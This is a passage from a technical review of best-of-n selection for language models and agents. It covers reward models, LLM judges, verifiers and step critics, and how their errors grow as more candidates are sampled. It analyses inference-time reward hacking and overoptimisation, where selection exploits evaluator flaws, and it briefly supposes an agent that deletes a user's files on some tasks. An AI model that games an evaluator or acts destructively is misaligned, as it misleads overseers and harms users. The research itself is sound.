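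Sampling too many candidates still does harm. An evaluator that ranks every response correctly, except that it puts the worst 1% at the very top, has a pairwise error of only about 2%. With this evaluator, the win rate peaks at 82% with nine or ten candidates and falls to 37% with 100, below the 50% from picking at random. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this weakness and suggest a variant that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of responses.

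The right standard for an agent depends on whether some of its failures are much worse than others. If every task either succeeds or fails, the two standards agree up to a constant factor, and both analyses support best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. But win-rate can be misleading when failures differ greatly in severity. An agent that does slightly better work than the base model on 99% of tasks and deletes the user's files on the rest has a win-rate of 99%. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average quality.

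### How often the curve can turn

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, as $n$ grows, the winner's expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. If it rises and then falls, a developer could search for the best $n$ by increasing it until results get worse.

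Their argument treats true quality as a function $r(u)$ of a response's rank $u$ in the evaluator's ordering, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. Since the winner has rank $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, its expected quality is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it does not hold for every such reward. Suppose responses are correct if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. The top-ranked of $n$ candidates is then correct with probability $0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$. This is 40% for one candidate, 61% for three, 5% for 45 and 63% for 1,000, so the probability rises, falls and then rises again.

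The theorem does hold for best-of-n if $r(u)$ itself turns at most once. Suppose true quality rises with rank up to some point $u_0$ and falls beyond it, as it would if the evaluator were reliable except for its highest scores. Integrating by parts and dividing the slope of $f$ by the positive number $u_0^n$ gives

$$\frac{f'(n)}{u_0^n} = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{u}\Big)\Big(\frac{u}{u_0}\Big)^{n} du.$$

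As $n$ grows, the positive contributions below $u_0$ shrink and the negative ones above $u_0$ grow in magnitude, so the total can change sign only once, from positive to negative. After that, the expected quality keeps falling.

Khalaf and colleagues designed one experiment to meet this condition. They made a proxy agree with the true score except among the highest-ranked responses, where they reversed the relationship, and true quality rose and then fell as expected. They also trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Some of these proxies produced the same rise and fall, while others matched the larger model's scores so poorly that any selection did harm.

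When the curve of true quality against $n$ has only one peak, a program such as HedgeTune can find it from a sample of responses whose true quality is known. But an average over many tasks can have several peaks even if the curve for each task has one, so a developer who stops increasing $n$ at the first decline may miss a better result at a larger $n$, though reaching it would take more computing.

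### Why errors can take over at the top

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that as the pool of responses grows, the success rate of best-of-n approaches the share of correct responses among those with the highest scores. If only 60% of the responses with an evaluator's top score are correct, best-of-n with a very large pool will succeed about 60% of the time, even if the evaluator is very accurate overall.

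Heavy-tailed errors can make the highest scores less reliable than lower ones, even when the errors are independent of quality. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, half of all responses have quality 1 and half have quality −1, and the error exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^2$. Of the responses that score at least 2, 90% are good. This falls to 60% for scores of at least 10 and 51% for scores of at least 100. To score at least 100, a good response needs an error of at least 99 and a bad one needs an error of at least 101, which is almost as likely. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the share of good responses is 99% for scores of at least 2 and approaches 100% as the minimum score rises.

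Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, responses that score above a high enough threshold are on average no better than unselected ones. If the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses rises without limit as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result on power-law errors, described earlier, also depends on the relative heaviness of the tails.

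To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues had Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret but also consistent with light tails, and a search for text with unusually high scores found none extreme enough to change that conclusion. Light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors, so heavy tails are probably not the main cause of overoptimisation in models like this one. However, Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light-tailed errors assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they note that real errors probably aren't.

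Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how normal scores can produce overoptimisation without that assumption. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, then selection helps at first and eventually fails. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

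$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

$n^\star$ is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. When the means differ by 1, $n^\star$ is about 23 for standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, but almost 270,000 for 1.0 and 1.2. Two reward models with similar accuracy on pairs of answers can therefore behave very differently in large pools, and tests on small pools may not reveal the difference.

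Yano and colleagues used six reward models from the top of a recent ranking to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as the number of candidate answers grew. Selecting answers with a high-ranking reward model can therefore still lead to overoptimisation, which happened especially often with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

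For this reward model, they tested a rule that stops sampling early without knowing which answers are correct. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores seen so far, assumes the higher-scoring curve represents the correct answers, and stops once the number of samples reaches the estimated $n^\star$. The rule improved accuracy and reduced computation on problems where large pools lowered accuracy, but brought no improvement where accuracy would have kept rising with more samples. It would also mislead if wrong answers scored higher on average, because it would treat them as correct.

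### Verifiers that only accept or reject

Some evaluators only accept or reject each candidate, without ranking them. For example, a coding agent might write patches until one passes the available tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts can't make an accepted answer more trustworthy.

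Iyengar gives an exact formula for a single task. Let $s$ be the chance that a response passes, and $a$ the chance that it passes and is correct. If the agent submits a random response from those that passed, it succeeds with probability

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

The success rate rises with $n$ towards $a/s$, the share of passing responses that are correct. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time, and the tests pass 90% of its correct patches and 10% of its wrong ones. Then $a = 0.09$ and $s = 0.18$, so even unlimited attempts give a success rate of only 50%. A single unchecked attempt by a stronger model that is right 80% of the time would be better.

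Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its original tests as the verifier and judged correctness by the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+. Programs that passed the original tests failed the fuller tests more often when they came from weaker models. Several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they had.

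Iyengar found that wrong answers from more capable models are more likely to pass the tests. The two findings are consistent because a more capable model also gives fewer wrong answers. If 20% of the strong model's wrong patches passed instead of 10%, and 90% of its correct patches still passed, 95% of its passing patches would be correct.

Across many tasks, later attempts are also less productive because they go mostly to hard problems. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate per attempt on MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Any answer a verifier accepts on such a problem is very likely wrong.

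Stroebl and colleagues accounted for this by giving each correct program a value of 1, each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty, and each program that failed them a value of 0. Even with computing treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because later attempts added more wrong programs than correct ones. For some weak models, the best number was zero when the penalty was greater than the value of a correct program.

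## Language models as judges of competing answers

An LLM judge is easier to adapt than a trained reward model, because a developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt, without any training data. But its grades are coarse, and when several candidates share the top grade, the agent has to choose among them at random. A grade can also change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers, and even between identical calls, whereas a reward model's score for a given text is normally fixed.

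### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it doesn't

Some of a judge's errors recur each time it scores the same answer, and others vary from call to call. The score of candidate $i$ is then

$$s_i = q_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the systematic error $b_i$ stays the same for a given judge and prompt, and the random error $\varepsilon_i$ differs between calls and averages zero. Averaging $k$ scores per candidate divides the variance of the random error by $k$ but leaves $b_i$ as it was. Suppose there are ten candidates, and quality and both kinds of error each have a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian formulas from earlier then give:

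| Scores averaged per candidate | True gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Repeated scoring reduces the inflation, but about 60% of it remains however often the judge scores each answer. A developer can also make the judge always output its most likely grade, which makes the scores more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since the judge may repeat a wrong grade.

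*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured random error by having two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. These errors were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on more than a quarter of the tasks. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts would probably be more stable for answers that differ more in quality. The order of the answers also varied between repeats, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for one position.

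The wording of the prompt can also affect the verdict. In a smaller test with ten of the tasks, an equivalent version of the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. Repeating a single prompt can't reveal this kind of error.

Other systematic errors depend on the style or content of an answer. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a large language model add a particular feature to wrong answers while keeping them wrong. They tested whether this made seven smaller models, acting as judges, prefer the wrong answer to the right one more often. The average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points, and that of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, which is worse than chance. One feature was new or unusual information, which judges overvalued even when it didn't improve the answer. A judge with this bias would consistently favor unusual proposals, in addition to any advantage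 they gain from noisy scores. However, Lai and colleagues kept only the features that raised the error rate and calculated the average on the same questions, so selection probably inflates the 6.9 points as well.

Scores also vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 across ten runs of one judge, but 0.10 to 0.22 across three judges. Some of the variation between judges comes from leniency, since one judge averaged 0.90 on a measure where another averaged 0.82.

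Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive how much each source of variation affects a model's average benchmark score. With $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each, and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}.$$

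The terms represent differences between questions, differences between answers to the same question, remaining noise, and differences in leniency between judges. Adding questions shrinks every term except the one for leniency, which made up over 94% of the variance on one benchmark when a single judge scored one answer per question. Any bias shared by the whole panel stays in the average but doesn't appear in the formula.

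A judge's leniency affects the ranking of candidate answers only when different judges score different candidates in the same pool. When one judge scores the whole pool, the error that harms selection is the judge's undue preference for particular answers, which Zhu and colleagues count as part of the remaining noise.

### Why overall agreement misleads

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels across many prompts, but a high correlation doesn't show that the judge can choose between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a judge gives 90 to every edit for an easy bug and 20 to every edit for a hard one. If most edits for the easy bug work and most for the hard one fail, the correlation is high. The judge still can't help an agent choose an edit, because the agent compares edits for the same bug, and those all get the same score.

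Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates these two abilities. Within-prompt correlation is the correlation that remains after subtracting each prompt's average from the judge's scores and from the trusted labels. Recovery measures the result of the selection itself:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}},$$

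with each quality averaged over prompts. A recovery of 0% means that the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means that it does as well as always picking the best candidate. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same grade, the agent gets 0.74 on average and recovery is 0%.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 graded each answer separately from 0 to 100. The trusted labels came from an earlier evaluation project, and Landesberg acknowledges that they are only a proxy for true quality. The overall correlation between GPT-5's grades and these labels was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Recovery was only 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

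Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Given these figures and the within-prompt correlation, ranking answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that ranked each prompt's answers at random could still have reached about 0.41.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave both answers the same grade in 67% of pairs. In a smaller test with 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top grade 99% of the time. Averaging five grades per answer reduced this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

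In the Gaussian model without ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. The true gain from selection is $\tau^2 M_n/\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and always choosing the best candidate would gain $\tau M_n$. Dividing one by the other gives $\tau/\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, which is the correlation between score and quality. The number of candidates cancels out. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on about 500 prompts comes close to this prediction:

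| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The weak result in the main test therefore doesn't apply to every judge. The labels don't fully explain it either, since the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30% on 512 maths problems with known answers.

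The choice of candidate answers can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the original four. An agent's proposals usually come from a single model and may be very similar. In a pilot where one model gave four answers to each of 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%. That recovery figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

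Using a judge to choose an answer might be less accurate than using no judge. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge choosing among four answers picked a correct one on 3 of 30 questions. Taking the first answer was correct on 4 questions, and a majority vote was correct on 6. These differences are too small to show that the judge reduced accuracy.

### Comparing answers directly

Asking a judge which of two answers is better forces it to look for a difference. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% when GPT-5 graded each answer separately to 3.9% when it compared them directly, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate grades tied although the labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison gave a verdict on nearly all of these, and 78.5% of the verdicts were right, so GPT-5 could detect many differences that its separate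 grades didn't show. About 500 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the overall figures, but both methods judged the same pairs.

Comparison lost its advantage over separate grading when the judge had to choose among four answers by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% with separate grades and 12.3% with comparisons, which also used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 79.8% with separate grades and 68.6% with comparisons. Both samples are small. GPT-5's separate grades had recovered only 21.0% in the main test, so the results seem to depend heavily on the setup.

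Comparisons can also be inconsistent, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no clear winner. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that such cycles rule out the usual shortcuts for sorting, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Judges may also favour an answer because of its position, so developers often run each comparison in both orders. Showing the judge all the candidates at once takes fewer calls but makes position bias worse and harder to correct.

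An answer's style can also bias judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive, long-winded or flattering answers swayed judges more in direct comparisons than in separate grading, even though the prompt asked only how well each answer followed instructions. The judges also seldom rated equally good answers as tied. A direct comparison may therefore reveal a real difference in quality or give style more influence.

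More candidates make the best one harder to identify. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents' runs picked the one sound run less accurately from a larger set than from a pair with one flawed run. Some decline is inevitable because the sound run has to outscore every flawed run in the larger set.

### Gains that grow with more candidates

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much more encouraging results. Two small language models answered 200 science questions and 200 medical questions. For each question, a judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, chose the answer it judged best from 4, 8, 20 or 40 candidates. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the chosen answers. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40. Selection helped in all 32 combinations of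 answering model, judge, subject and number of candidates.

These gains are compatible with Landesberg's low recovery. Landesberg's judge, GPT-5, had only general criteria such as accuracy and clarity, whereas Zhang and colleagues' judges received a detailed rubric for each question. The answers Zhang and colleagues used also came from weak models and may have varied more in quality, in which case even a modest recovery would give a large gain.

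The gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40, a factor of 2.2. In the Gaussian model, the gain is proportional to $M_n$, which rises from 1.03 to 2.16 over the same range, a factor of 2.1. As measured by the grader, selection worked about as well at 40 candidates as the model predicts from the result at 4, with no sign of overoptimisation.

But the grader may share some of the judge's errors. If $\kappa$ is the covariance between their errors, the gain that the grader measures is

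$$\frac{(\tau^2+\kappa)\,M_n}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}},$$

whereas the true gain has only $\tau^2$ in the brackets. Both grow with $n$ at the same rate, so steady growth can't rule out shared errors. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a third of the measured gain would be error.

The judge and the grader may share some errors. They used the same rubric, so both could reward an answer that met its criteria but contained a mistake the rubric didn't cover. GPT-OSS-20B also belongs to the same model family as the grader, but that can't fully explain the gains, because the Qwen judge's choices improved the results in every setting too. The scoring methods also differed, since the grader scored each criterion separately and the judges gave one overall grade. Selection very probably found answers that met the rubric better, but without human grading or another independent check, it isn't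 clear how much of the 17.2-point gain reflects better answers.

Judges from different model families can still make correlated errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had two Qwen models and one Gemma model judge the same wrong programs. The three judges unanimously accepted 16.4% of them, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

### How far the winner's score exceeds its quality

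Landesberg, Zhang and colleagues and *When the Judge Should Not Decide* measure the quality of the chosen answers but don't compare it with the judge's scores for them, so they provide evidence about regret but not about inflation.

Zhou measured inflation directly as the number of candidates grew. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and also judged them, accepting or rejecting each one without seeing the unit tests. Those tests provided an independent measure of whether the chosen program worked:

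| | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the chosen program | 47% | 88% |
| Chosen program passes the tests | 27% | 29% |
| Difference | 20 points | 59 points |

The 20-point difference for one program is due to the judge's leniency, and selection added the other 39 points. With 16 programs, the agent appears to have a correct one if the judge accepts any of them, but the chosen programs were hardly better than ones picked at random.

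In a related test with only one program per problem, the same judge accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. This gap may overstate how useful the judge is for choosing between answers, because it mostly compares programs for different problems. The judge may have recognised which problems were easy without being able to tell correct programs from wrong ones for the same problem. Alternatively, few problems may have had both correct and wrong programs to choose from.

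The amount of inflation depended on the judge and the prompt. On the same programs, the difference at best of 16 was 38 points for the larger Qwen3-8B and 52 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 72 points with a lenient prompt and −11 with a strict one, because the judge then rejected many working programs. Requiring Qwen3-8B to write its own solution before judging reduced its difference from 38 points to 23. The same requirement raised the difference for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 to 64, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

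Zhou found a similar difference of 35 points on 30 competition maths problems, again with the best of 16. This result is less certain because about a third of the answers had no readable final result. All the judges in these selection tests were fairly small models, so the figures may not apply to a stronger judge such as GPT-5.2, whose inflation Landesberg didn't measure.

More data can greatly reduce inflation when the errors are random. In another experiment by Hu and Tang, models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds. The final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. Asking Zhou's judge about the same broken program 256 times would not help if the judge mistook it for a working one on most calls.

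## Judges and critics choosing an agent's steps and runs

Zhou's judge could examine a complete program, just as an evaluator choosing among an agent's finished runs can examine each complete run. An evaluator choosing the agent's next step has to predict the results of that step, every time the agent takes one.

### Predicting what a step will lead to

The quality of a step depends on how the environment responds and on how well placed the agent then is. Let $h'$ be the history after the step, including the environment's response, and let $V(h')$ be the agent's chance of finishing the task from there. Then

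$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,V(h') \mid h, a\,\right].$$

A critic that scores a step in advance can be wrong about the response, about its value, or about both. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, separated these two parts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. A small language model proposed four actions at each step. In one test, the researchers tried each action for one step in a copy of the environment, and the critic scored the resulting situations. In others, a second model predicted the response, and the critic scored the predicted situations:

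| How the agent chose its action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Single proposal, no selection | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic, with responses predicted by an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with responses predicted by a trained model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with real responses | 70.4% |

The trained model's predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the response followed from what the agent had already observed, but only 26% of the time when an action revealed new objects, such as the contents of a drawer. When the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the real responses before the critic scored them, the success rate was only 59.1%. Much of the critic's advantage depended on what an action uncovered, which a model can't reliably predict.

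Gao and colleagues also checked how well the critic ordered pairs of actions, by letting the agent continue three times after each action. The critic ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly. Three continuations give only a rough estimate of an action's quality, so the true figure is probably higher. Accuracy was 53% for the half of the pairs whose critic scores differed least and 71% for the quarter whose scores differed most. If the critic had badly overrated a few actions, the pairs with the largest score differences should have been among the least reliable. But the critic was trained on the same agent's behaviour, so probably few of these actions were unlike those in its training data.

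### How choices compound over 20 steps

Suppose an evaluator picks a harmful action at 5% of steps, independently of its other choices. The chance that it picks at least one harmful action in 20 steps is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. That chance would be 18% at a 1% rate and 88% at a 10% rate.

Many bad picks do no lasting harm because the agent notices and repairs them. If it repaired four out of five, a 5% error rate would have the same effect as a 1% rate with no repairs. But a bad pick can also make later ones more likely, since an overrated action may lead to a situation unlike the critic's training data. If the error rate rose from 5% to 20% after the first bad pick, the chance of at least one in 20 steps would still be 64%, but the expected number would increase from 1.0 to 2.1.

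Small improvements also compound. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% triples the chance of 20 steps without a bad pick, from 12% to 36%. This helps explain how Gao and colleagues' critic raised the success rate by 13.5 points over majority voting even though it ordered only 57% of pairs correctly.

Choosing among finished runs can achieve a similar gain. If the unaided agent has a 12% chance of a clean run, five independent runs include at least one clean run 48% of the time. A judge would need to pick a clean run in about three quarters of those cases to match the 36% from better step selection. But runs of the same task are rarely independent. If the agent fails at the same hard step in every run, choosing among the runs can't help, whereas a critic choosing individual steps might select a rare proposal that gets past it.

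### A critic for a web agent

Biré and colleagues tested step selection on 590 tasks across 15 live websites. A vision-language model, which reads screenshots as well as text, proposed three actions at each step, and a small critic chose one. To train the critic, they first collected runs in which the agent often picked a proposal at random. They then repeatedly let the critic choose in new runs, added the results to the data and retrained it. The critic could therefore learn from failures caused by its own overestimates, unlike one trained only on a fixed dataset.

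| Model proposing actions | One proposal | Random choice of three | Critic's choice of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |

The critic improved all three agents. For the two stronger models, choosing at random among three proposals scored more than 10 points lower than asking for only one. The prompt asked for varied actions, so the proposals probably included weaker ones, which the critic had to avoid to improve on the ordinary agent.

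Biré and colleagues also varied the number of candidates for the smallest model, using one critic trained on data with three proposals per step and another trained on data with five:

| Proposals per step | Critic trained with three | Critic trained with five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.7% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| 8 | 54.5% | 52.1% |

They conclude that performance is best when the number of proposals matches the training data. But the margins of error are about one percentage point either way, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The clearest change was in efficiency. With the first critic, successful runs averaged 9.7 steps with three proposals and 13.4 with eight.

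Biré and colleagues suggest that larger pools contain actions unlike those in the critic's training data, as well as filler such as refreshing the page. The agent has only eight types of action, including waiting, refreshing and restarting, and the prompt encourages it to propose different types, so asking for eight proposals pushes it towards actions it would seldom choose otherwise. The longer runs suggest that the critic sometimes picked these actions, which is consistent with it overestimating rare ones. Success rates alone can't show whether the critic's scores were too high. A direct test would compare the scores with what happened after the chosen actions, separately for familiar and unfamiliar actions.

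Training provided more direct evidence of overestimation. The critic used implicit Q-learning, in which a setting controls how strongly the best actions in the data influence the estimated value of a situation. At 0.8, underestimating a value is penalised four times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount. This worked for GPT-4.1's data. For the two Qwen models, whose data contained more failures, it made the critic overconfident and the agents less successful, so the researchers lowered the setting to 0.7, where the ratio is 2.3. This shows that inflated scores harmed an agent's choices, but not that the inflation was worst for unfamiliar actions.

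In another test, the smallest model's success rate was 45.6% with a critic trained on the 72-billion-parameter model's runs and 43.1% with one trained on GPT-4.1's runs, compared with 55.7% with one trained on its own runs. Critics trained mostly on strong agents' runs may have had few examples of the weaker agent's typical mistakes and so rated them too highly. The lower success rates fit this explanation, but they could also mean that the critics underrated good actions.

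Results on Google Flights tasks suggest that a critic can transfer well to unfamiliar websites even if it transfers poorly to another agent's actions. The smallest model succeeded 26.2% of the time unaided, 48.3% with a critic trained on Google Flights, and 42.7% with a critic trained on three other travel sites. These figures have margins of error of about 6 points.

Sometimes the right action isn't among the proposals. Biré and colleagues examined a flight search that the smallest model always failed and GPT-4.1 always completed, and they treated GPT-4.1's actions as correct. The smallest model failed to propose the correct action at about half of the steps. When it did propose the correct action, the critic chose it only 27% of the time. Picking one of three proposals at random would succeed 33% of the time if only one were correct. Biré and colleagues see the missing proposals as the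 main problem, but these figures suggest that the critic also chose badly. The example is a poor guide to the critic's usual accuracy, though, because they chose a task that the agent always failed, and other routes to the goal may also have worked.

### Where a step's label comes from

The web critic built on earlier attempts to turn a run's final result into labels for individual steps. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024), Zhai, Yang and colleagues let an agent explore a tree of possible actions and estimated each action's value from the average result of the runs that passed through it. They then trained a second model to prefer the action taken at each step of the best run over the lowest-valued alternative. This model chose among several proposed actions at each step of a new task.

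This model raised the score of an agent running on Phi-3-mini, a small language model, by 103% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and by 75% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. These are relative gains from a low starting point, on test sets of 100 tasks each. Zhai and colleagues also found that a model trained mainly on Phi-3-mini's actions improved agents running on other language models. The transfer results with the web agent were weaker, so a model that helps one new agent may not help another.

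Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, also explored a tree but labeled each action with the best result found after it instead of the average. This resembles Q-learning's use of the highest next score, except that the maximum here is over observed results. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of success after a certain action. If the tree contains one continuation, the label is 1 with probability 30%. If it contains four independent continuations, at least one succeeds 76% of the time. (This ignores discounting.)

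The higher label is reasonable if the agent will later be able to find the successful continuation again, but it is too high on average as a forecast of what the agent will achieve by acting as usual. In this example, actions with more explored continuations get more inflated labels, which favours them over rare actions. A developer could reduce this effect by exploring the same number of continuations after each action or by averaging their results.

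### How bias can reverse two actions

A critic can predict the success of whole runs fairly well and still be poor at choosing between two actions. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested this with critics from PPO, a common reinforcement learning method for training language models. They took partly completed tasks in ALFWorld and WebShop, sampled several next actions, and ran the task to the end several times from each one. The critics ranked the actions less accurately when more steps remained, and their accuracy was close to chance for the decisions farthest from the end. Early decisions also have the most time to lead the agent into unfamiliar situations.

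Liu and colleagues also derive a condition for when bias can reverse the order of two actions. Suppose each action's average score is within $B$ of its true quality. The better action then has the higher average score whenever

$$q_1 - q_2 > 2B.$$

If the difference is smaller, the critic may underrate the better action by $B$ and overrate the worse one by $B$. With $B = 0.05$, for example, actions worth 0.60 and 0.52 could receive average scores of 0.55 and 0.57. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because the error isn't random. The critic may still rank the actions correctly, though, since any bias that both actions share cancels out.

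The same argument works when the limit on bias differs between actions. If the bias is at most 0.02 in either direction for a familiar action and 0.20 for an unfamiliar one, the critic can reverse their order when their true qualities differ by up to 0.22. These limits allow the critic to underrate unfamiliar actions as well as overrate them. Even a tiny bias matters when candidates score almost the same. Half of the pairs in Gao and colleagues' test had scores within 0.008 of each other, so a difference in bias of that size could have changed the critic's preference in any of them.

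Liu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, trains the critic to predict both the total reward and whether the task will succeed. When training the agent, SCALE gives the success prediction more weight the more accurate that prediction has been. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.4% for ordinary PPO. Removing the accuracy weighting lowered the average score on a test of tool use from 51.8 to 48.0. These results show that better critics can improve training, but they are only indirect evidence about best-of-n, because SCALE doesn't use the critic to choose among proposals once the agent is trained.

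### Choosing among finished runs

A judge of finished runs must decide from long records of commands and outputs whether the agent succeeded. Kwok and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a successful run on Terminal-Bench higher than a failed run of the same task. Using a 20-grade scale and taking the probability-weighted average of the grades raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Judging each run 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for any one alone. Sixteen repeats should remove most random error, so the small gain suggests that most of the remaining mistakes were systematic.

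Kwok and colleagues limit the number of comparisons by arranging the runs in a random circle and comparing each with its two neighbours. They then compare every run with the few that did best. With 20 runs and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. The leaders' first-round results count towards their final scores, so early luck can raise those scores, but these results are only 2 of each leader's 21 comparisons.

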